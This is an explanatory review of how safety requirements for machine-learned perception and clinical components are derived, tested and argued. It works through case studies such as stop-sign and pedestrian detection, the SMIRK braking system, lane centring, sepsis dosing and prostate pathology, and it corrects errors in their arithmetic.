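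For α = 0.5 the factor is 3, and for α = 0.9 it is about 1.22. A planner that already keeps a fixed gap around obstacles can use a smaller factor if the team knows the maximum width of the objects. The guarantee applies only to detections that reach the minimum overlap, so it doesn't protect against an object the detector misses. Enlarging the boxes wouldn't help with SR3 either, because a box three times as wide gives a less precise position for the sign.

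### From frames to whole signs

A car needs to notice each stop sign in time, and it has many frames in which to do so. Paterson and colleagues explain how a team would turn a requirement about signs into one about frames. The team would choose a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, estimate how many signs the car will encounter in that distance, and work out in how many frames the car must detect each sign. Paterson and colleagues don't show the arithmetic that leads to 95%.

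Suppose one missed sign in 10,000 miles is tolerable and the car meets 1,000 stop signs in that distance, so it may miss one sign in 1,000. The car misses a sign if its detector fails in five particular frames in a row. Consider two detectors that both find signs in 95% of frames and meet SR1. If the first detector's misses are independent, its probability of missing a sign is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, which is far below the limit. If the second detector's misses are fully correlated, so that when it fails in the first frame it also fails in the next four, the probability is 5%, which is 50 times the limit.

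Misses in successive frames are likely to be strongly correlated. The frames are nearly identical, and a trained network gives the same output for the same input. A branch that hides half a sign in one frame will probably still hide it a tenth of a second later.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the arithmetic for a similar system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The system has 12 images in which to find each sign and confirms it if at least 6 contain a detection, so it fails if 7 or more are misses. If each image has an independent miss probability p, the probability of failure is:

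P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. The result equals the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the failure probability to about 5 in 100,000. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different approximation and gave a miss rate of 0.19, with 5 detections required out of 12. Under Pai's formula, that combination would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice the target.

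Pai's derivation is much clearer than the step from SR1 to MLR1, because a reader can follow it from the safety objective to the number. But both have the same weakness when misses are correlated across images of the same sign. A detector that never detects one sign in ten and detects the others in every image has a miss rate of 0.1 per image. It meets the per-image requirement but fails on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

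Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent, but replies that the formula is only used to set the requirements, and that the team must verify all of them on realistic sequences of images. One of those requirements is the original limit for whole signs, so the detector in the example would fail verification. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the requirement for single images can't replace the one for whole signs. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", which is true only if the misses are independent.

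Verifying the limit for whole signs takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 2 in 10,000 therefore takes about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure. For single images, Pai estimates that a team would need 26,393 independent samples to be 99.9% sure that the measured error rate is within 0.012 of the true one. Halving that tolerance would require four times as many.

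### Rewriting MLR1

A team could replace MLR1 with four requirements:

| Label | From | Measure and threshold | Conditions | Method of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR1a | SR1 | Detector reports the sign in at least 95% of frames | Frames with a stop sign within 80 metres, at the confidence cut-off used in the car | Count detections in labelled frames with measured distances |
| MLR1b | SR2 | Detector reports a stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames | Frames without a stop sign, at the same cut-off | Count false reports in continuous footage of ordinary drives |
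| MLR1c | SR3 | Reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one | Every detection counted as correct under MLR1a | Compare with surveyed sign positions |
| MLR1d | Tolerable rate of missed signs | Fewer than 1 sign in 1,000 has five misses in a row | Complete approaches, from 80 metres to the stop line | Replay recorded approaches to different signs |

The threshold in MLR1d comes from the illustration above, and a real team would use its own figures for tolerable misses and frames. All four requirements apply at the same cut-off, so the team can't report the recall at a low cut-off and the false-report rate at a high one.

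The first detector from the average-precision examples fails MLR1a, the second fails MLR1b, and the third passes both. MLR1a leaves out the words "on the planned path" because the model's input is a single image, which doesn't show the car's route. Covering every stop sign in view is simpler, but the detector could then do well on average and badly on the signs on the route, so the team should also report the result for those signs. MLR1c depends on whatever converts a box into a position, which may include another sensor, so the team would have to test MLR1c again after integration.

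The thresholds refer to the true rates, so a test score of exactly 95% is not enough. With 1,000 independent frames, a detector would need to find the sign in about 962 of them to give 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%. The requirement should also include the confidence level, because otherwise one assessor may accept 950 detections and another may not.

### Conditions and sample sizes

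MLR2 extends the required performance to a table of conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare has four settings (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60), and ambient light can be normal, bright or dark. The sign can be unobscured, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and its damage can be absent, minor or severe. Here the context determines the conditions in the requirement, since the list comes from the description of where the car will operate.

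Someone still has to define most of the levels. Two people could easily disagree about whether an afternoon had medium or high rain, but not about how many millimetres fell per hour if they used the same gauge. Fog levels could similarly be defined by visibility in metres.

It is also unclear whether the model must reach the threshold on average across all conditions or in each combination of them. Suppose 5% of the test frames have dense fog, and the detector misses every sign in those frames but finds all the others. Its overall rate is 95%, so it passes if the team pools the results, even though a car using it would miss stop signs in dense fog.

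If the requirement applies to each combination in the table, the team must test 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5% in each one. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 independent successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The team therefore needs at least 59 samples with no misses for each combination, or 101,952 altogether. Fifty-nine successive frames of the same sign would not count as 59 samples, because they are far from independent.

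Even a good detector would fail this test. With a true miss rate of 2%, it would have only a 30% chance of no misses in 59 samples, so it would fail in about 70% of the combinations. The team could allow two misses in 124 samples per combination with the same confidence, but it would need 214,272 samples in total.

Some combinations are impossible or very rare, and the team can leave out the impossible ones. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose doing this systematically for faults and other conditions that degrade a car's camera. They sort these into five groups, including manufacturing variation and wear, and list the combinations within each group. Each row of the resulting tables becomes a set of conditions attached to a performance requirement, so the team doesn't write separate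 robustness requirements.

Removing infeasible combinations of states shrinks only one of the five groups. The group for everyday use, which includes scratches and knocks, drops from 144 combinations to 108, while the other four stay at 72, 36, 12 and 24. If the team treats the groups separately, it has 252 combinations to consider. But a scratched lens may also be ageing and in low light, and combining the groups to cover such cases gives about 81 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the problem of choosing the most critical combinations to future work.

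A team could instead test every pair of conditions. The stop-sign table has only 183 pairs, and each frame covers 15 of them. But some difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, involve three conditions at once. It probably makes more sense to test all the pairs and then add the larger combinations that seem dangerous based on expert judgment or earlier failures. The team still could not claim to have verified MLR2 for every combination.

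### Requirements on the data

Paterson and colleagues derive DR1 and DR2 from the data pattern's claim about relevance, and DR3, DR4 and DR5 from its claims about accuracy, balance and completeness. They also describe the sort of evidence a team might offer:

| Requirement | Evidence in the example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | "Sufficiently" has no measure |
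| DR2: all road signs in the images are ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team must remove irrelevant signs | Removing German signs does not add British ones |
| DR3: each label box contains the whole stop sign, including hidden parts | Training for labellers and random checks | No limit on how large the box can be |
| DR4: equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code | Rare wildlife signs merged into one class; surplus speed signs removed | The numbers are equal only after changing the classes |
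| DR5: samples of every viable combination of conditions | Too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones | No minimum number for each combination |

A label box that covers the entire image would satisfy DR3. Since testers measure the detector against these labels, loose boxes would make the position results meaningless. The team could add a requirement that no edge of the box be more than two pixels outside the sign, and have a second labeller check a random sample.

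The evidence for DR4 shows the difference between meeting a requirement and changing it. The developers didn't have enough pictures of some wildlife signs, so they treated several kinds as one. That may be sensible, because a car probably needs to respond to them in the same way. But the data still doesn't contain equal numbers of each sign, so the team should rewrite DR4 and justify the new version. Equal numbers were also a doubtful goal to begin with. Paterson and colleagues explain that balance is meant to provide enough examples of each class to meet the safety requirements, and a stop-sign detector may need many more images of stop signs and of things that resemble them than of deer warnings.

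The evidence for DR5 covers one condition at a time. A data set could have many images with heavy rain and many with half-hidden signs but none with both, so the check has to count combinations. A single image of each combination would satisfy DR5 as written, but a model is unlikely to learn much from one picture of a damaged sign in fog.

DR1 is the hardest to make checkable, because two cameras can differ in an almost unlimited number of ways. The team could instead test how those differences affect detection, by photographing the same 500 scenes with both cameras, running the detector on both sets and requiring the detection rates to differ by less than one percentage point. This would measure the difference that matters to SR1, though it wouldn't show that the cameras are alike in every respect.

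### Concepts that are hard to measure

Stop signs are an easy case because the law defines their shape, colour and wording, but someone still has to decide whether the requirement covers a hand-held sign at roadworks, a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement, or a sign so overgrown that only one corner shows. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, survey methods for writing such requirements. They find that many of the difficulties start with concepts that people use easily but can't fully define. The standard example is "pedestrian".

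Labelled examples don't remove the difficulty, because people don't label consistently. The survey cites an experiment in which participants labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. A model that had learned the first set of labels perfectly would score 81% against the second, so a requirement of 95% would be pointless. Road signs are surely easier to label than web pages, but a team should still measure how often its labellers agree before it chooses a threshold.

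Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe several partial remedies. One is a partial specification, which lists some properties that every instance must have without fully defining the concept. A structured labelling tool made the web-page labels more consistent. Another method compares the concepts that occur in a field's documents with those in a data set, and treats the differences as gaps in the data. Other researchers use human vision as the standard, so if a driver can still recognise an object in a distorted image, the model should too. This fits well with safety requirements based on a careful human driver, but it doesn't provide a standard where people disagree.

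Translating a physical condition into simulation settings can be just as awkward. Paterson and colleagues illustrate a fog test in which the detector's score falls below 0.90 once the simulated fog passes a level of 0.5. If normal fog never exceeds that level, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough. But 0.5 is a setting in a mathematical model of fog, and someone has to find out how many metres of visibility it corresponds to. Until then, the team can infer very little from the test about how the detector will perform on the road.

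Researchers have also tried to make the metrics account for danger. *EPSM* (2025) points out that common detection scores leave out safety-relevant facts such as speed. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall, in which missing a dangerous object lowers the score more than missing a harmless one. This improves on counting all misses equally, but the weights depend on the driving scenario and need their own validity argument. Like MLR1, a weighted score can also hide a failure if good results on many objects make up for missing one that the car was about to hit.

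The survey found few practical methods for tracing a model's requirements back to the system's. Some researchers use tables that link each requirement to related items, but a link doesn't show why meeting one requirement is enough to meet another. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour "satisfaction arguments", which make that reason explicit. Writing one for MLR1 would have meant explaining why a score of 0.90 ensures detection in 95% of frames, which would have made the error hard to miss.

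The survey acknowledges that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to write, lacks detailed guidance on how to structure ML safety requirements or judge whether they are good enough. Pai adds that the survey doesn't cover how to derive these requirements from a system's safety objectives. The open questions listed by Paterson and colleagues include how to define precise metrics and how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective.

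## Trials of derived requirements on perception and medical systems

Researchers have applied this approach to cars, a train, hospital software and a wildfire alert. One of the earlier trials concerned a self-driving car that must stop for people at a pedestrian crossing. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives 17 numbered requirements for the component that finds pedestrians in the camera images, then checks a public data set and a trained model against them.

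### Pedestrians at a crossing

The researchers, from York and the car supplier Bosch, began with the requirement that the car stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car would drive only in the UK and in daylight, but in varying weather. They trained a neural network on JAAD, a collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. Twenty-five of the videos show designated crossings.

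| Requirement, shortened | Outcome |
|---|---|
| RQ1: identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing from 50 metres away | Miss rate measured, but no limit to compare it with |
| RQ1.1: miss nobody in more than 1 frame in 5 | Not tested, for lack of a suitable processing pipeline |
| RQ1.2: locate pedestrians within 50 cm | No test reported |
| RQ2: perform as required throughout the ODD | Impossible to assess with images from five locations |
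| RQ3: perform as required despite defined component failures | Impossible to assess without images from worn sensors |
| RQ4, RQ5: road images from a vehicle, with UK types of crossing | RQ5 not met: no pelican crossings, for example |
| RQ6: the types of pedestrian found at UK crossings | Not met: no people with disabilities, no umbrellas |
| RQ7, RQ8: image format and camera position like the car's | Met |
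| RQ9, RQ10: sufficient range of environments and pedestrians | Partly met: no fog, nobody running |
| RQ11: sufficient range of distances | Not met: most pedestrians are very close |
| RQ12: sufficient range of partly hidden pedestrians | Some examples, but more needed |
| RQ13: examples of the effects of system failures | Not met |
| RQ14 to RQ16: accurate boxes and labels | Too little information about the labelling |
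| RQ17: comparable numbers for each class and feature | Too little information about the numbers |

Gauerhof and colleagues explicitly counted only RQ7 and RQ8 as met, and their verdict on RQ7 is doubtful. They judged it met because the cameras had a compatible resolution. But they had introduced RQ7 because cameras also differ in other ways, such as lens distortion, and they mention elsewhere that JAAD's videos came from consumer cameras. The word "representative" in RQ7 was loose enough to allow a generous verdict.

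The network often missed small pedestrians. Gauerhof and colleagues measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of confidence cut-offs. The rate was 8% for unobscured pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, rising to 62% for the smaller group when more than three quarters of the body was hidden. These are poor results for a safety component, but RQ1 doesn't specify a tolerable miss rate, and an average over many cut-offs can't show whether the network meets RQ1.1, which concerns successive frames in a running car.

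JAAD was not collected for cars on British roads, so it was bound to fall short of the requirements. But the requirements turned a general concern about the data into a list of images to collect, such as ones showing pelican crossings, fog and people running.

### Where the 50 metres came from

Gauerhof and colleagues justify the distance in RQ1 by calculating that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. Its top speed in town is 60 km/h, and comfortable braking slows it by about 20 km/h each second, so it stops in three seconds. But 50 metres is how far the car would go in that time without slowing down. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, so it stops in 25 metres.

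The mistake is on the safe side. At 60 km/h, the extra 25 metres gives the car another 1.5 seconds to confirm a detection before it must brake. Losing 20 km/h every second is also fairly hard braking, and at half that rate the stopping distance really would be 50 metres. A team could therefore defend the number, but only with a different justification.

The choice of distance strongly affects the results. A person who is 60 pixels tall at 50 metres would be 120 pixels tall at 25 metres, and the network's miss rate is 47% at the smaller size and 8% at the larger. RQ11 also depends on the distance, because it requires images taken from as far away as the point where the car must decide.

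Another assumption behind RQ1 is wrong and understates the danger. The paper counts people as close to the crossing if they are within one metre of it, and assumes that anyone further away won't start to cross before the car arrives. A car at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in three seconds, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time. Someone four metres from the crossing when the car is 50 metres away would therefore step onto it just ahead of the car. By the time this person is within one metre, the car is about 14 metres away and can't stop comfortably.

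Gauerhof and colleagues wrote down the speed, the braking rate and the one-metre rule, so readers can redo the arithmetic and easily find both problems, which they could not find from RQ1 alone.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a complete pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and published its whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The team, from Swedish companies and research institutes, followed AMLAS and believed it was the first to do so comprehensively without the method's authors. The team adapted many of SMIRK's requirements from the crossing study, and in some of the data requirements it replaced "sufficient" with more specific terms such as "the complete range".

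In SMIRK, a radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a component called the safety cage, compresses the relevant part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so the cage rejects the detection. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

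The cage is there because of two hazards. The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

The team kept the ODD very small: single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The detector learned from three of the figures and the cylinders. For the final test, led by engineers from a separate company, the team held back a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. These are the main results from that test:

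| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with no more than one miss | At least 99% | 99.9% | 97.7% |

(The first two rows are shares of all images, including the few without a pedestrian. As a share of images with a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9% within 80 metres, and 98.0% with the cage.)

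Neither version meets all four requirements. The detector alone produces too many false detections, and with the cage it has too many sequences with repeated misses. Borg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the system with the cage passed, because their test allowed 3% of sequences to fail, while the written requirement allows 1%. One of the numbers may be a mistake, but the paper doesn't show which one came from the safety analysis. The team would probably have noticed the mismatch if they had given a reason for requiring 99% of sequences to pass.

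The system performed much worse on the construction worker than on the average pedestrian. Within 50 metres, the cage rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, and 2,546 of them (92%) showed the construction worker. With the cage on, the system therefore missed between 8% and 9% of the construction worker's images at that range, over the 7% limit. Presumably nobody in the training data wore similar clothes. Borg and colleagues checked children separately, whom they describe as the most troublesome group, and found that the requirements held. They report no such check for the construction worker, although SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet on a country road.

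Missed images may matter even more in the running system, where an object that the cage rejects once stays rejected. One wrong rejection could stop the car from braking at all. This didn't happen in the simulator, but only four of the whole-system scenarios included the construction worker.

The tests used 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In another 13 scenarios, which had a shape instead of a pedestrian, it never braked. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second even though it had about a second to brake. The radar may have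 detected the pedestrian late. The tests measured the delay from the radar's warning to braking, so a late warning would still give a delay of zero.

Borg and colleagues list several other weaknesses. The simulator contains only the objects someone has added, so the detector saw very few kinds of harmless object. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared a simpler one, which may have affected the results. The cage was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The team also found the test scores confusing, because a detection with a badly placed box counts as false even when the box contains a pedestrian, though braking would be the right response to many of these detections.

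A more basic problem is that the team didn't derive the thresholds from how many missed pedestrians or needless stops would be tolerable. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the 7% and the 0.1%. The team did show that SMIRK could reach these numbers.

A satellite wildfire alert system had a similar pair of hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. According to Paterson and colleagues, Hawkins and others applied all of AMLAS to the system and explained how each stage controlled both hazards. This shows that AMLAS can produce a complete argument for a very different kind of system, though here it was applied by its own developers.

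### From failures per hour to a model's score

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to derive the thresholds in safety requirements. Their example is a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway, using a learned model to detect the lane markings. Each requirement on the model follows a fixed form, with places for the context, metric, threshold, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence.

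| Level | Requirement, shortened |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Error in the car's estimated sideways position above 0.66 metres for no more than 143 frames in a row |
| Perception | No more than 0.94 seconds of extrapolating from earlier markings |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
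| Model | Mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 metres |

The chain is much easier to follow than the one from the stop-sign requirements to mean average precision. It also contains mistakes. To get the required accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors become more likely the longer they last, by 5% with each frame, and that the chance of 143 errors in a row must be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They find that the initial error rate p must be below 0.027. They don't print the equation, but this one gives the same answer:

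p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the requirement is 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the result against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they don't describe either. An assessor therefore could not judge whether the mitigations justify the difference.

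The calculation is flawed because its growing probability exceeds 1 by the 76th frame and reaches about 27 by the last. If the probability is capped at 1, the same target allows an initial error rate of about 0.24, or an accuracy of only 0.76. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how errors persist from frame to frame, and the paper gives no evidence for the 5% figure.

The paper appears to assume that frames are independent when it sets the limit on undetected markings. It allows no detection in up to 79.8% of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of 94 such frames in a row is 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A stretch of worn paint could easily cause a run that long.

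The last requirement has the wrong units, since mean squared error is measured in square metres. A model whose detections are always 0.8 metres off has a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres, so it would pass even though its error exceeds 0.66 metres in every frame.

Shahbeigi and colleagues did not train or test a model in this study, and they leave the full derivations to later work, which may fix some of these problems. Their method for covering different conditions is promising because it makes it harder to test a model in good weather and merely assert that it is robust elsewhere. They start by writing performance requirements for a small part of the ODD, such as sunny weather, then add other parts, such as rain, until they cover every condition that affects the model.

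### Two hospital systems

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which aims to maximize total reward, in this case given mainly when patients survived 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used the principles of AMLAS to define four hazardous decisions, then looked for them in 984,269 data points from intensive-care records.

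| Hazardous decision | Data points where it could arise | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

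Clinicians made 21,489 of these hazardous decisions, and the original model would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained model would have made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians.

The new model improves on the original by only about 6% and would still recommend thousands of decisions that Festor and colleagues call "'obviously' dangerous". A simple filter that blocked all four types would reduce the number to zero, but it might also block the right treatment for some patients, such as those with brain injuries who need high blood pressure. The first and third rows suggest that the definitions are too broad, since it would be surprising if clinicians made an obvious mistake more than half the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may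 have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

The study compares the model with clinicians but sets no limit on how many hazardous decisions are acceptable. It also uses only past records, so nobody knows what would have happened to patients who received the model's doses. Most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

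The other system, Paige Prostate Suite, was already used in hospitals. It analyses images of prostate tissue, and pathologists can consult its output while they make a diagnosis. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety case for its use at one of three National Health Service (NHS) trusts in a study. The software had regulatory approval, but they argue that approval can't account for how every hospital will use it. They therefore mapped the clinical workflow, from taking the biopsy to reading the slide, and looked for hazards in it.

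Paterson and colleagues describe a hazard, "True positive classification but under-annotated tissue map", that was discovered only during deployment. The software correctly flags a slide as suspicious for cancer but omits some of the suspicious areas from its map. A pathologist who relies on the map could underestimate how much cancer there is. This result would meet a requirement for accuracy on whole slides, so testing against that requirement would not reveal the hazard. The detection model was also trained on slides labelled only with an overall diagnosis, not with the locations of cancerous areas. After discovering the hazard, the team went back to its original hazard analysis.

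The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (July 2026) announced that the study's findings had been published. Good results at the study's hospitals are useful evidence, but a hospital with a different workflow would have to repeat the hazard analysis.

### Open problems on a driverless train

In safe.trAIn, a German project on a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track, Siemens started instead from a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*). For each relevant problem, the team wrote verifiable requirements and looked for a method to show that it had dealt with the problem. Experts had to set many of the thresholds by judgement, because it was often unclear how a given problem affected the safety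 of the whole train.

The team found suitable methods for most of the list but could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the problems:

| Problem | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Differences between synthetic and real data | A convincing way to show that they don't matter |
| Unreliability in rare, difficult cases | Ways to find these cases and to detect unfamiliar scenes reliably |
| Uncertainty in the model's outputs | The project did not address it |
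| Changes in the data once the train is running | Methods exist, but the team had not yet applied them |

The first two are also serious for SMIRK, since all its images were synthetic and its cage rejected a construction worker as unfamiliar. Zeller and Schnitzer comment that SMIRK's safety case is huge even though its ODD is very restricted, and that it's unclear whether the argument is complete or detailed enough. Their own list may not be complete either, and they recommend adding to it for each new use.

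They also set aside changes in what the model has to recognise, because people won't evolve during the life of a train. That is true of people, but trains last for decades and new kinds of vehicle may appear at level crossings. It would be safer to treat the absence of such changes as an assumption and review it regularly.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers this sort of argument for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers could use it to structure the AI part of the safety case that the United Nations rules of June 2026 call for.

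*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution, uses a worked case to set out the specification's main demands. Each AI safety requirement must trace either to a source, such as a vehicle safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of errors in the AI system. The team must justify why its refined requirements are a reasonable way to achieve the higher-level ones or prevent those errors. It must also link its data requirements to the AI safety requirements, argue that its design and development measures are effective, and give every test case pass/fail criteria. If the system meets a requirement for only some of its inputs, the team must tell the people developing the rest of the vehicle.

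Several of the trials would need to change to meet these demands. To test RQ1, the crossing study would need a maximum miss rate, and the SMIRK team would have to choose between 97% and 99%. The lane-centring study has the traceability the specification calls for, but its justification for 0.889 would probably not satisfy a careful assessor.

The specification doesn't supply the thresholds. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it doesn't specify which AI safety requirements a system must meet. Two manufacturers could therefore set very different limits for the same function, and an assessor would have to compare their reasons.

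The worked case is also a poor example of how to write requirements. It uses the stop-sign detector, with the same mean average precision of 0.90 and the same backwards link between overlap and distance. Its rule for false detections is that, where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, the rule would allow it to report a non-existent sign in 98% of them.

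Hawkins covers only some of the specification's requirements and a single pass through the process. He expects a team on a real project to go back and revise earlier steps. If the detector fails in thick fog, for instance, the team could collect more data, change the design, or agree with the vehicle's developers that the car will drive itself only up to a certain level of fog.

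## A pattern for interpretability and the requirements it yields

AMLAS lets a team add interpretability requirements where they affect safety, but "the model must be interpretable" is too vague to check. One assessor might accept a heatmap beside each result, while another might insist on a model simple enough to work through by hand. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents an argument pattern for this problem, which extends an earlier York pattern for machine-learned components. A team that uses the new pattern has to state who needs to understand the model, what they need to understand about it, and when.

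### Kinds of interpretability

Ward and Habli call a model transparent if people can understand how it really works. They suggest asking whether a person could work out the model's outputs from its inputs in a reasonable time. A person could do this for a scoring sheet that adds up points for age and blood pressure, but not for a neural network with millions of parameters.

A model that isn't transparent may still be explainable, meaning that further analysis can show people why it makes its decisions. A global explanation approximates the whole model with a simpler one, such as a short decision tree that usually gives the same answers. A local explanation identifies the inputs that mattered most to a single decision, for example by colouring the parts of an X-ray that influenced the result.

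Fidelity is how closely an interpretation matches what the model does. A transparent model has full fidelity because people look at the model itself, but explanations are often approximations. Suppose a decision tree agrees with a network on 950 of 1,000 patients, but the other 50 are the ones the network misdiagnoses. The tree then can't explain any of the network's mistakes.

### The claims in the pattern

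The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. Its three parameters are the model, the kind of interpretability, and the context. "Model" can mean one network or a whole system, and the context consists of a setting, a time, and an audience.

The team has to decide why it needs interpretability before it can choose which kind. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that can't allow an accident. The second project might put more weight on transparency, so that engineers can predict what the model will do.

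Three claims support the top one:

| Claim | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Right method | The method gives the required kind of interpretability and is suitably faithful to the model |
| Right context | Interpretations come at the right time, in the right setting, for the right audience |
| Right format | The audience can understand the interpretation, and it is relevant to them |

A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, but a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. An explanation that engineers can produce in their office is useless to a doctor who can't open it in the clinic. Developers mostly want global explanations of a model to improve its design, while its users want local explanations of individual decisions, so a team with both audiences would probably need two copies of the argument.

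The method claim has two parts because either can fail without the other. A printout of all of a network's parameters is faithful, but a doctor can't use it to understand why a patient received a particular diagnosis. A heatmap is the right kind of explanation for that doctor, but if it highlights a shadow on the lung when the network was responding to a marker in the corner of the film, it makes a badly founded decision look sound.

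Even explanations with high fidelity can mislead. Ward and Habli note that current methods don't capture causes, that several very different explanations can be equally faithful, and that a small change in the input can change the explanation a lot. They therefore want evidence that an explanation is faithful as well as evidence that users find it satisfying.

### The retinal system

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, described in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018). A first network produces a tissue map by assigning each point in a three-dimensional scan of the retina to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A second network takes the map and produces probabilities for various diagnoses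 and one of four referral suggestions, from "urgent" to "observation only". On 997 test patients, the system made the wrong referral suggestion 5.5% of the time. The two best of eight human experts, working from the scan alone, had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%.

In the completed argument, the model is the two networks together, and "interpretable" means that the system's logic is transparent. The audience is the retinal clinicians, who see the tissue map alongside each diagnosis during their normal work. The method is the structure of the system, which identifies the tissues first and then makes a diagnosis, as clinicians do. The format is also this structure, including the map.

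Ward and Habli presumed that the system could have been just as accurate without the map, and De Fauw and colleagues had tested this. A network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. The map therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, which is a good argument for including it.

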